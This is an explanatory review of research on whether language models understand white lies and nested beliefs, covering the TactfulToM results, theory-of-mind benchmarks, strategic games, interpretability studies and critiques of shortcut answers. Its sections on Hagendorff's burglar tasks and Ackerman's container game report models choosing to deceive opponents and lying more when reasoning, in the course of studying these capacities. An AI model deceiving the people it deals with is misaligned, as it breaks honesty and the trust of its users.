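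They label lie ability and lie detectability second-order, and present them as a stricter test. The label suits lie ability because the correct option always has the form "the liar believes that the target is unaware of the real reason". This attributes second-order ignorance rather than a second-order false belief, and the argument for a second-order requirement relies on much the same attribution of ignorance.

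The fixed form is also a weakness, because someone who understands that lies work on people who don't know the truth could choose the right option without reading the conversation. In the three wrong options, the liar believes that the target knows the real reason, is unaware that the target doesn't know it, or is unaware that the target knows it.

Lie detectability needs only a first-order attribution in this report's terms, because the question is who knows whether a remark was true. A model can usually answer by checking who was present when the truth came up. Liu and colleagues found DeepSeek-V3 doing this when they read through its reasoning. They object that detecting a white lie requires understanding the protective intention behind it, but the question isn't about intentions, so checking who had the information is the right way to answer it.

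### How people and models scored

Liu and colleagues tested models from four families, with release dates up to early 2025. Some were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers asked the other models each question twice, once for a direct answer and once with the added instruction "Let's think step by step", which is known as chain-of-thought prompting.

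People answered between 87 and 95 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the type. The models did much worse. Adding up the published class results gives these overall scores on Happé's two questions, with chain-of-thought scores for the models marked with an asterisk:

| | Comprehension | Justification | Justification, social evasion only | Justification, other four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
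| People | 92% | 95% | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-4o* | 71% | 54% | 25% | 75% |
| o1 | 43% | 38% | 6% | 63% |
| o3-mini | 27% | 36% | 3% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3* | 58% | 75% | 50% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 68% | 44% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-72B* | 36% | 57% | 11% | 92% |
| QwQ-32B | 21% | 44% | 8% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B* | 46% | 61% | 17% | 94% |

Liu and colleagues give Llama's justification score as 46 per cent in one place, but that is its comprehension score. Their class results add up to a justification score of 61 per cent.

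They conclude that models fail to grasp the real motives behind white lies. The last two columns suggest a narrower problem with excuses like Jamey's. Outside social evasion, three of the models chose the kind motive more than 90 per cent of the time, about as often as people did overall. On the excuses, they also did badly on the comprehension questions. Qwen2.5, for example, recognised only six of the 36 excuses as untrue.

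Liu and colleagues also combined the two questions, counting a model as understanding a white lie only if it answered both correctly. None of the four models whose combined results they plot reached 50 per cent. They interpret this drop as a sign that models may get each part right by chance or pattern matching without connecting the two. But one would expect a drop from combining any two imperfect scores. If DeepSeek-V3's answers to the two questions were unrelated, its separate scores of 58 and 75 per cent would give a combined score of 44 per cent. The low combined score is a reason to doubt that the model understands these conversations well, but it adds little to the evidence from the two separate scores.

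Models did better on the lie-ability questions than on the lie-detectability questions. DeepSeek-R1 got about 75 per cent of the lie-ability questions right, compared with 87 per cent for people. GPT-4o answered 69 to 74 per cent of the second-order belief questions correctly, depending on the level. Liu and colleagues think that models either can track what characters believe but fail to use it when reasoning about the lie, or track beliefs only superficially. They also tried a prompt that encourages a model to take a character's perspective, which raised GPT-4o's belief score by two points and lowered its lie-ability score by one.

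### Whether Jamey was lying

Comprehension scores fell as the truth became less explicit. DeepSeek-V3 scored 79 per cent at Level 1, 52 per cent at Level 2 and 35 per cent at Level 3. GPT-4o also started at 79 per cent but fell only to 61 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that models spot contradictions well but are bad at inferring a deception from its motive.

These percentages are based on few answers. DeepSeek-V3's 35 per cent is eight correct answers out of 23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 55 per cent. Its fall from 27 out of 34 at Level 1 is still too large to put down to chance, but GPT-4o's fall could be due to chance. The levels also contain different scenarios, because some lies can't plausibly be told without revealing the truth, so the kind of story may account for part of the change.

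A more basic difficulty is that the official answer at Level 3 may not be the best one. Jamey could dislike expensive restaurants and also really have to work, and nothing in the printed conversation rules this out. Nobody says that Pearl's restaurant is expensive, although she brings it up after a joke about five-star restaurants. Marithza, who has just agreed that upscale places can feel stiff, happily accepts the invitation. A cautious reader could reasonably choose the option that Jamey "actually has to work this weekend", which the justification question treats as wrong.

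Jamey's excuse is convenient, so a reader could reasonably suspect it. But deciding whether to believe it depends on how often people's excuses are false, not on how well one reasons about beliefs. A model that takes people at their word would do badly on these questions even if it could follow every belief in the conversation. This may explain much of the gap between social evasion and the other classes, though Liu and colleagues don't report how often models chose the option that accepted the excuse.

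The human participants had help with this problem because each received a conversation together with all the questions about it, whereas each model prompt contained only one question. The fact question gives the real reason, and the options for the lie-ability question treat the remark as a lie. A person who was unsure about Jamey's weekend could therefore have learned from the next question that the excuse was false.

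The human scores come from 12 people, who together answered questions about 15 of the 100 conversations. Two or three people answered each set, and the percentages are consistent with 38 answers to each of Happé's two questions. That is enough data to show that the questions were fairly easy for people in those conditions, but not how people do on each class or level. The formats also differed, since people answered the comprehension question with yes or no, while the reported model scores are for multiple choice.

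### Answers in the wrong format

Some of the models' errors look like failures to answer in the required form. The standard prompt for multiple-choice questions tells the model to give the option number "with nothing else". The chain-of-thought version keeps this instruction but also tells the model to think step by step. A model can't follow both instructions in its written answer, and if it writes out its reasoning, the scoring program may not find the answer.

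The lie-detectability results fit this explanation. In one version of the test, the model lists every character who knows the answer, and in another it says yes or no for each character. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score on the yes-or-no version from 45 to 54 per cent, but cut its score on the list version from 33 to 7 per cent. Longer reasoning is unlikely to make a model both better and worse at the same problem. Lists are harder because one wrong name makes the whole answer wrong, but this was also true without chain-of-thought prompting, so it doesn't by itself explain the drop.

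Llama's results are more extreme. When asked to list the characters who knew a piece of information, it got 31 of about 140 lists right with the direct prompt and only one with the chain-of-thought prompt. With the same chain-of-thought instruction, it answered about two-thirds of the yes-or-no versions correctly.

QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, got none of the fact questions right in the emotional-soothing class. These questions ask only who discussed something, and every other model correctly answered more than half of the ones about the real reason. QwQ also got only two of the class's 132 belief questions right, far fewer than it would have by guessing. A model that can follow a conversation at all is unlikely to do this badly, so many of its answers were probably missing or in a form the program couldn't read.

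OpenAI's reasoning model o1 may have had the same problem. In the social-evasion class, it scored 50 per cent on the fact questions about the real reason, while GPT-4o scored 100. It correctly answered 31 per cent of the comprehension questions in that class when they were multiple-choice and 75 per cent when it answered in its own words. Liu and colleagues were surprised that OpenAI's reasoning models did worse than GPT-4o. We can't tell how much of that difference has to do with white lies until someone checks the raw answers.

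All three OpenAI models got all seven justification questions about emotional soothing wrong, and every other model got all seven right. The questions evidently have so much in common that they work like a single question. If GPT-4o had chosen differently on that one point, its overall justification score would have been 62 per cent instead of 54.

### Explanations in the models' own words

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to explain each lie in a sentence, without options to choose from. DeepSeek-V3's justification score fell from 75 per cent to between 26 and 36 per cent, depending on the scoring method, and GPT-4o's fell from 54 to between 17 and 27 per cent. Liu and colleagues conclude that the options had inflated the scores and that models struggle to work out a kind motive unaided.

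That may be partly right, since recognising a good explanation is easier than producing one. But the free answers were scored by matching each one to the original option it most resembled. One method counted shared words, and another used a small language model to compare meanings. In the third, DeepSeek-V3, one of the models under test, picked the closest option.

Suppose a model answers that Jamey pretended to have to work so that Pearl wouldn't feel bad about the restaurant. This explanation is good but shares several words with the wrong option that Jamey actually has to work. A method that scores answers by their resemblance to the options could easily match it to that one. People usually mention a lie when they explain it, so many sensible answers would have this problem.

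Such mistakes seem likely given the results for the easiest class, stories in which adults protect a child's imagination, for example by saying that Santa is real. GPT-4o chose the right motive for all nine stories when it had options, but both it and Llama scored zero when they answered in their own words with chain-of-thought prompting. It seems far more likely that the scoring missed their explanations than that these models couldn't say why parents tell children about Santa. A person could have checked by reading the answers, as Happé's raters did, but Liu and colleagues don't report that anyone graded them by hand.

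DeepSeek-V3 was better at lie detectability at Level 3 (9 correct answers out of 23, or 39 per cent) than at Level 1 (9 out of 34, or 26 per cent). Liu and colleagues suggest that it was less confused about who knew what when nobody had stated the truth. But with so few answers, a difference of that size would often arise by chance, so it may not need an explanation.

### Newer models

Later models do very well on short white-lie stories. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, gave the 2023 set of Strange Stories to GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. They asked Happé's two questions and gave full marks only for a correct answer with correct reasoning. All four models got full marks on the white lies, as did Claude with its extended reasoning switched off. Sarcasm and double bluff were the only kinds of story on which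 any model lost marks. Judging by the scores, there were probably only three stories of each kind.

CogToM has many more white-lie questions, with 111. Tong and colleagues gave them to 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. The models answered each question five times, choosing from four options in a different order each time, without explaining their choice. Most scores were between 80 and 95 per cent on the group of tasks that includes white lies, irony and jokes. People also found the white-lie questions clear, and two annotators working separately chose the same answer 96 per cent of the time.

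However, GPT-5.1 generated most of CogToM's stories and their draft answers from examples that the researchers supplied, and it was also one of the 22 models tested. People checked every item, but a story that a model writes to illustrate a white lie probably still makes the motive obvious, which may make the story easy for other models.

The contrast with TactfulToM may partly reflect progress, since most of the models that did well are newer. In CogToM, average scores across all tasks rose from about 50 per cent for the early models to over 80 per cent for the best ones of late 2025. But DeepSeek R1 took both kinds of test. It got full marks on the white-lie Strange Stories, while on TactfulToM it answered 63 per cent of the comprehension questions and 68 per cent of the justification questions correctly. For that model, at least, the difference lies in the tests. Helen's story states that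 she wanted a rabbit, but a reader of Jamey's conversation has to guess that the excuse is false.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published results on TactfulToM or any other white-lie test for a model released in 2026. There also seem to be no published TactfulToM scores for GPT-5 or other models of its generation. The low TactfulToM scores therefore come from models that are almost two years old or older, and they don't show how well current models understand an excuse like Jamey's.

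## The case that language models track second-order beliefs

A model that accepts Jamey's excuse as true may still be able to track what one character thinks another believes. Several groups of researchers argue that models can do this. They have asked models direct questions about nested beliefs, had them play games against opponents who try to anticipate their moves, and traced what happens inside them as they process a story.

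### Questions about nested beliefs

Hagendorff (2023) wrote new stories for *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* because existing ones might have been in the models' training data. In the first-order version of one task, the model plays the housemate of someone, say Tom, who wants to see an extremely expensive item. Only the model knows that the item is in room B. When Tom asks where it is, the model points to room A, so Tom will look there. In the second-order version, the item is in room A and the model points to room B, but someone has told Tom that the model plans to trick him by recommending the wrong room, so he should look in room A. A parallel task uses a misleading label on a box.

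GPT-4 answered 95 per cent of the second-order questions about rooms correctly and 99 per cent of those about labels. Each figure comes from 240 prompts, made up of 120 wordings with the options in both orders.

These scores are weaker evidence of second-order reasoning than they look, because in both tasks the right answer is also where the item really is. A model that ignored Tom's beliefs and reported the item's location would score 100 per cent. GPT-4 can't have done that throughout, because it also got at least 97 per cent on the first-order tasks, where the item's location is the wrong answer. But it could still have passed both the first-order and second-order tasks by assuming that people go where someone points unless they have been warned.

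Hagendorff then changed the tasks so that the model had to deceive someone. A burglar asks where the expensive item is, and the model has to protect it by choosing which room to point to. GPT-4 pointed to the room without the item 98 per cent of the time. In the harder version, a friend has told the model that the burglar knows about its plan to trick him. The model should then point to the room where the item is, because the burglar will go to the other one. To work out this double bluff, the model has to consider what the burglar believes about the model's plan.

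An ordinary lie is the wrong answer here, so these tasks are a much better test. GPT-4 chose the double bluff in only 12 per cent of the prompts about rooms and 62 per cent of those about labels. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so GPT-4 was nearly always telling the ordinary lie in the room prompts. When Hagendorff told it to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge, its scores rose to 70 and 73 per cent. Although these scores are lower than the 95 per cent, they are better evidence of second-order reasoning. Some of the remaining errors may have had little to do with beliefs, since the models often lost track of which item was where. The tests also date from July 2023, so the failures are weak evidence about current models.

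Keller and Eisenmann's (2026) review in *Understanding Large Language Models* presents such successes alongside evidence that models that pass a published second-order task sometimes fail a reworded or altered version.

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, went beyond the second order. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words, on subjects such as infidelity and competition at work, and asked whether statements about the characters' mental states were true or false. They count the thinker's own state, as Dennett did, so their order 3 should correspond to what psychologists call second-order. The top row of this table follows from their published totals:

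| Their order | Psychologists' order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | second | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | third | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | fourth | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | fifth | 93% | 71% | 82% |

The adult scores are hard to match because they are based on majority judgments, which are usually more accurate than one person's. More than 29,000 people each judged a single statement, and the adults as a group got a statement right if most of those who saw it judged it correctly. GPT-4's lead at the sixth order was not statistically significant, so it is less secure than the study's summary suggests.

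The scores don't fall steadily as the order rises. GPT-4 did worse at order 4 than at order 6, and the human participants did worse at order 4 than at order 5. This would be odd if extra layers were what made a statement hard. But each order had only 14 different statements, each used in four conditions, so a few awkward ones could easily produce such a dip. The results are therefore stronger evidence for success at order 3 than for any claim about the highest order a model can handle.

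A true-or-false format also allows for a lot of luck. LaMDA, an older Google model, answered "true" every time and scored 50 per cent. A statement with several layers may also be easy to reject because it doesn't fit the story. Street and colleagues accept that shortcuts could explain scores like these and that they did not examine how the models reached their answers. They add that a model could have the ability without reasoning as people do, as long as its process is "sufficiently general and robust".

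White lies involve knowledge and feelings as well as beliefs, and Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *ToMATO*. They had two copies of Meta's Llama-3-70B play characters with different goals and personalities. Before speaking, each copy wrote a thought that the other could not see, beginning with words such as "I feel" or "I think that she feels". The researchers used these thoughts as the correct answers to about 5,400 multiple-choice questions. Some second-order questions concern a false belief, such as when Bob thinks that Alice is relieved but she is frustrated.

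| Mental state in question | First-order: GPT-4o mini | First-order: people | Second-order: GPT-4o mini | Second-order: people | Second-order false belief: GPT-4o mini | Second-order false belief: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 76% | 88% | 65% | 88% | 60% | 84% |
| Intention | 80% | 97% | 65% | 94% | 47% | 78% |
| Desire | 82% | 94% | 76% | 84% | 72% | 78% |
| Emotion | 77% | 94% | 72% | 81% | 72% | 72% |
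| Knowledge | 73% | 97% | 70% | 88% | 59% | 94% |

GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but usually below people. The knowledge row is closest to the argument about white lies, which depends on what a liar thinks the listener knows. In that row, the model did much worse than people when the character was mistaken. It matched people on mistaken beliefs about emotions. However, people answered only 32 questions of each type, so their scores could easily be off by 15 points.

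The choice of wrong answers weakens the test. Shinoda and colleagues took them from what the same character thought at other points in the conversation. If the question is what Bob thinks Alice feels, the options are four of Bob's thoughts about Alice, and Alice's real feeling is not among them. A model can therefore pick the thought that fits that point in the conversation without distinguishing what Bob thinks Alice feels from what she actually feels. Choosing the option that shared the most words with the question scored 46 per cent on mistaken beliefs about knowledge. But Shinoda and colleagues checked for individual words that gave answers away, and found fewer than in three other benchmarks.

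### Games against an opponent who anticipates

A story test has one right answer, and both the story and the answer may be in a model's training data. In a repeated game, the best move depends on what the opponent has just done, and the opponent is reacting to the player. A model therefore can't have memorised the best moves for a new match. It could still have learned general tactics from text, so games don't rule out every shortcut.

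Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used two such games in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. In the inspection game, the participant played an employee who chose whether to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while an employer chose whether to inspect. The employee did best by working when the employer inspected and shirking otherwise. The employer was a computer program that tracked the employee's choices and accounted for what the employee would expect it to do.

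The researchers inferred how deeply each player reasoned by fitting several mathematical models of choice and comparing how well they predicted the player's moves. A "reinforcement learning" player repeats moves that have earned rewards, without modeling the employer. A "fictitious play" player estimates how often the employer inspects. An "influence play" player also considers how its own moves affect the employer. After shirking for a while, it predicts that the employer will expect more shirking and inspect.

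Influence play best described both the 67 human players and GPT-5, and GPT-5 earned about as much as they did. Without special prompting, GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model shirked in nearly every round. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to predict the employer's choice before making its own, it also earned about as much as people did, and influence play then described it best.

Sohail and colleagues call influence play second-order, but they use the term as game theorists do. "The employer expects me to shirk" attributes to the employer one belief about what will happen, so psychologists would call it first-order. Their other game, a version of rock-paper-scissors, goes deeper. Participants played 40 rounds against each of three programs, which reasoned at levels 0, 1 and 2. To beat a program, a player has to reason one level above it:

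| Program's level | What the player has to think | Psychologists' order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It will follow its habit | none |
| 1 | It expects me to follow my habit | first |
| 2 | It thinks I expect it to follow its habit | second |

The researchers replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z because language models favour some of the usual names over others. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three programs. Its scores rose as the programs became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. A statistical model that estimates a player's level each round placed GPT-5 one level above its opponent more often than at any other level, even against the level-2 program. People showed this pattern clearly only against the simplest program. Of the 251 people in the study, 184 played this game.

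This is the best behavioural evidence that a language model can act on second-order beliefs, but the contest with people was uneven. GPT-5 was given the results of the last ten rounds and had no time limit, whereas people had no written record and three seconds to choose. Memory and time may therefore explain much of its lead over people. They don't fully account for its success against the level-2 program, since a player who remembers every round still has to work out the right reply.

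The more serious doubt is that the fitted models only describe a pattern of choices. A player could produce the same pattern by learning how the opponent tends to respond, without considering what the opponent expects. In the inspection game, influence play best described the moves of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash when the researchers told it to predict the employer's choice, even though most of its predictions were wrong. GPT-5's fitted model also underestimated how often GPT-5 switched between working and shirking, giving 43 per cent of rounds when the actual figure was 53 per cent.

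In rock-paper-scissors, the estimates left out the 45 per cent of rounds in which no level of reasoning stood out. In the rest, players who more often reasoned at the right level did not reliably score higher. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the models made their choices, because the companies that own them don't let outsiders look inside.

### Acting on what others know

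Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, designed a different game to test whether models use what they can work out about other minds. The model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. Players come and go from a room while others put objects into containers and move them around. At the end, one player has to name the contents of a container, and a right answer earns a point. Before that, the model can tell or ask a player something for a half-point penalty, or pass without one.

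Suppose B puts an apple in a bag and leaves, and D then replaces it with a ball. If B is about to answer, the model should use half a point to tell B about the ball. If B had seen the swap, the model should pass. If the model had been outside when the contents might have changed, it should ask B. If an opponent is about to answer, the model should pass or lie.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When they had to act without writing out any reasoning, models older than GPT-5 failed every task. Some newer models did as well as people at tracking what others knew or believed, but none did much better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date. When they could write out their reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

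Some evidence suggests that the newer models really tracked beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to a story had little consistent effect on the models that answered at once, but adding events that changed what someone knew or believed made them less accurate. A model that relied on the story's superficial features should have had no more trouble with the second kind of addition than with the first.

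Lying helped when an opponent had the right answer but not when the opponent was already wrong. Models that could reason first were much better at telling these cases apart, and they also lied more often. However, the newest versions Ackerman tested, from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series, lied less than earlier ones. Ackerman suspects that companies trained them to be more honest, so a model that doesn't lie may still be able to. The human comparison group had only ten people, recruited through online groups about AI alignment.

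All of this requires only first-order attributions. To decide whether to lie, the model has to consider what C thinks is in the bag, but not what C thinks anyone else believes. The study therefore shows that models can use beliefs strategically, but it isn't evidence about second-order beliefs.

It does give a reason for caution about question-and-answer tests of either order. When Ackerman asked several models directly what the teammate thought was in the container, they were right 99.7 per cent of the time. But when they had to act at once, they made the right move in only 64 per cent of the scenarios where it depended on whether the teammate's belief was true or false. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, that figure rose to 97 per cent. The models evidently understood the rules and could report the belief, but often didn't use it to choose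 what to do. A model might likewise say correctly what Helen thinks her parents know, but not use it to explain her remark.

### Beliefs inside a model

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them in a series of layers. Researchers can try to read a character's belief from these numbers. They can also change the numbers and see whether the model's answer changes. This is a stronger test because information can be present in a model without affecting its answers. Outside researchers can use these methods only on models whose inner workings are public, so none of the studies described here covers GPT-5 or the newest Claude and Gemini models.

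Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true from a character's point of view and whether it was true from an all-knowing observer's. Shifting the activations in the direction for "true for the character, false for the observer" improved the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions, while random shifts had little effect on its answers. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that similar classifiers work on models that take in images as well as text.

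*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model finds what a character believes. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model labels the characters, containers and drinks by their order of appearance, and stores the labels of the matching character and container with each drink. To answer, it uses "Carla" and "cup" to look back and identify the second drink as the relevant one, then looks back again to retrieve what that drink was.

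The researchers tested this on Llama-3-70B by copying activations into the original story from a second one, in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. When they copied the activations at the end of the question from a late layer, the model's answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activations carried the word itself. When they copied them from a middle layer, the answer changed to "beer", which is wrong for the original story and doesn't appear in the second. This makes sense only if the copied activations represented "the first drink", which is beer in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, and the researchers found the same mechanism in two other models, one with 405 billion parameters.

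This is impressive evidence that the models weren't just guessing a likely word. But the stories are very simple, the researchers used only examples that the model answered correctly, and all the beliefs are first-order. If a story says that one character can see what another is doing, the model uses a further lookback to add what the observer has learned, but the question is still what somebody believes about a container.

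Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, looked for second-order beliefs. They began with contexts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one part of the activations, which they call a slot, holds a colour, either the real one or the one Anna believes the cup to be. Another part, the router, determines which of the two the model gives as its answer. Altering the router switched a model's answer from the real colour to the believed one, or the reverse, every time. Removing the belief router from the model OLMo-2-7B cut its correct answers about Anna's belief from 96 per cent to none.

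In the second-order test, the model reads "Ben thinks the cup is blue. Anna knows the cup is actually red." It then has to complete "Anna thinks Ben thinks the cup is", and the right answer is blue. The basic version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, got 9 per cent right, and the version trained to follow instructions got 94 per cent. The largest commercial models made no mistakes. The basic version got at least 99 per cent right when the prompt took it through Ben's belief and then Anna's view of it, so it seems to have had the ability but not to have used it without that guidance.

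But blue is also the right answer to the question of what Ben thinks, so a model that ignored the words "Anna thinks" would pass. The same problem affects the main finding about second-order beliefs inside the model. A part of the activations that controlled answers about one person's belief also controlled answers about the nested belief, at 90 per cent of its usual strength. Steele and colleagues conclude that the model stores both kinds of belief in the same slot. They may be right, but the result would be the same if the model were treating the second-order question as a first-order one.

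A further experiment avoids this problem. Steele and colleagues gave another Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters, stories about deception involving three colours, so that the nested belief differed from the first-order one. The model used a separate router for the nested belief, and the router for first-order beliefs could not replace it. This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model has a distinct representation of a belief about a belief and uses it to answer. It comes from a single model, and Steele and colleagues describe their second-order results as preliminary.

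It is also unclear whether the mechanism is specific to minds. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers gave models sentences about paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations as well as beliefs. For example, a flower might be red in reality and purple in a portrait. The part of the activations that selected the right colour for one kind of context also worked for the others, at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of full strength. The models also had a separate router for a photograph of a painting, as they did for a belief about a belief.

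This may be a general way of keeping different versions of the facts apart, and the model may handle "Anna thinks Ben thinks" much as it handles a picture within a picture. That would not show that the model fails to track nested beliefs. Someone who follows a white-lie story has to keep what the liar thinks the listener knows separate from what the listener actually knows, and a general mechanism could do that as well as a special one. But it could not, on its own, work out from the events of a story what each person has had the chance to learn, or why anyone would want to spare another's feelings. In the three-colour stories and most of the others, the text states the beliefs outright.

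## The case that high scores can come from shortcuts

In the early 1990s, long before anyone gave these tests to language models, psychologists argued about whether the minority of autistic people who passed false-belief tasks were using shortcuts. Uta Frith, John Morton and Alan Leslie suggested in 1991 that these people might be "hacking out" a strategy for the tasks. Happé notes that such a strategy might still work after small changes to a story, or might work only when people are told explicitly who has seen what, as they are in false-belief tasks but not in everyday life.

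Her Strange Stories partly settled the matter. The autistic participants who had passed second-order tasks also did well on the stories, so their success extended to quite different material. But each of them gave at least one wrong mental-state explanation, which none of the non-autistic adults did. One autistic participant explained the captured soldier's double bluff by saying "he just wanted to tell the truth".

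Some participants who had failed the belief tasks used a cruder shortcut, giving the same explanation for many different stories. One explained most of the stories as jokes, and so was right about the actual joke stories. Another kept saying that characters had made a mistake or couldn't make up their minds. Happé suspects that these participants had once heard such explanations of particular puzzling remarks and remembered them without learning when they apply. She thinks these stock phrases may account for the group's average of five correct mental-state explanations, which would look like understanding to anyone who saw only the correct answers.

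### Five shortcuts and how to expose them

A language model has far more stock answers to draw on, because its training text may include the tests, their marking schemes and many ordinary conversations about presents. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) call a correct answer reached this way "right for the wrong reasons". In one of their examples, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens.

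| Shortcut | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered test items | The training text contains Helen's story and its correct explanation | Use new plots, or questions that nobody has published |
| Word association | Forks go with kitchens | Swap the two places in half of the stories |
| Tracking who was in the room | Anne looks where the fork was when she left | Let Anne watch through a window, or hear about the move by telephone |
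| Stock knowledge of manners | People praise presents to be polite | Let Helen know that her parents overheard her complaining |
| Hints in the answer options | The right option shares the most words with the question | Match the wording of the options, and see how well a model does without the story |

Tracking who was present is easy to mistake for second-order reasoning. A model could follow the rule "find the last thing that everyone named in the question learned together". In the ice-cream story, John and Mary were last together when the man said he would stay in the park, so the rule gives the right answer to where John thinks Mary has gone. No reasoning about what John thinks Mary believes is needed. To detect this shortcut, a test could have John hide behind a hedge and hear the man tell Mary about the church. The right answer is then the church, but the rule still gives the park.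 A good test would include both versions, because a model could pass the new one just by giving the van's real location.

Memorisation is harder to rule out because companies rarely publish their training data. Keller and Eisenmann think GPT-4's training data probably included the theory-of-mind stories from earlier studies. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of memorisation by comparing models' scores on the public and secret questions of a social common-sense test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did about equally well on both sets. The researchers consider this inconclusive because the models might have trained on similar questions from elsewhere.

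Exposure to a test doesn't guarantee success either. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included test questions from BIG-bench, a large public collection. One set in the collection tests whether a model can tell what follows from statements such as "John knows that Ann thinks that there is milk in the kitchen". GPT-4 scored 43 per cent on it, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 63 per cent.

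### Small changes to familiar stories

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve classic false-belief stories about as well as nine-year-olds, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to two of Kosinski's stories.

In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99 per cent to "chocolate" as what Sam believes is in the bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 gave 98 per cent to "basket" as where John thinks the cat is. Both answers are correct for the original stories but wrong for Ullman's eight variants:

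| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark telephones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
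| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than they do in an average score. If a machine got a hundred small products like 3 × 7 right and then failed completely on 213 × 261, it would probably have memorised the small products rather than got 99 per cent of the way to multiplication. GPT-3.5's answers could also depend on irrelevant details. When the bag was transparent and the prompt asked what Sam loves eating, the model favoured popcorn, but an accidental double space made it favour chocolate instead.

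Shapira and colleagues turned these changes into a larger set of questions and gave them to several OpenAI models. GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5 per cent of the questions about original stories like the one with the cat. It scored 83 per cent when someone had told the character about the move and 69 per cent when the question was about the person who moved the object. When the containers were transparent or the object was on them, it scored zero. These percentages come from only 73 examples across all five kinds of story.

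An older model, text-davinci-002, did better than GPT-4 on three of the four kinds of altered story, scoring between 67 and 94 per cent. This doesn't show that it understood more, because the character in these variants is right about where the object is, so a model can pass by just reporting the object's location. Newer models had improved on the original stories and seem to have applied the false-belief answer to stories that only looked similar.

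In one of Shapira and colleagues' examples, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move. Its answer added an absence that isn't in this story but is always in the classic version.

These models are now out of date, and there seem to be no published results on Ullman's eight stories for models released in 2025 or 2026. Good results would be hard to interpret anyway, because newer models may have trained on such variants, as Ullman expected would happen once they were public. Hu and colleagues call it "training away" a test when a company corrects the particular failures that people find, and scores rise without any change in how the model solves such problems. They recommend testing models whose inner workings are public and which nobody is updating.

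In Ackerman's container game, irrelevant additions to the story had little consistent effect on the newer models that answered immediately. This is some evidence of progress on new material.

### Naming a mental state and using it

Another way to look for shortcuts is to ask several questions that depend on the same mental state. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote 1,147 two-sentence stories with the help of language models, and three people checked each one. In a typical story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. A model then has to say whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. A later version of the study added newer models,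 including GPT-5:

| | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Nearly all of the stronger models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, but many did not use this to predict what she would do. GPT-5 predicted behaviour no better than Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, and worse than o1-preview.

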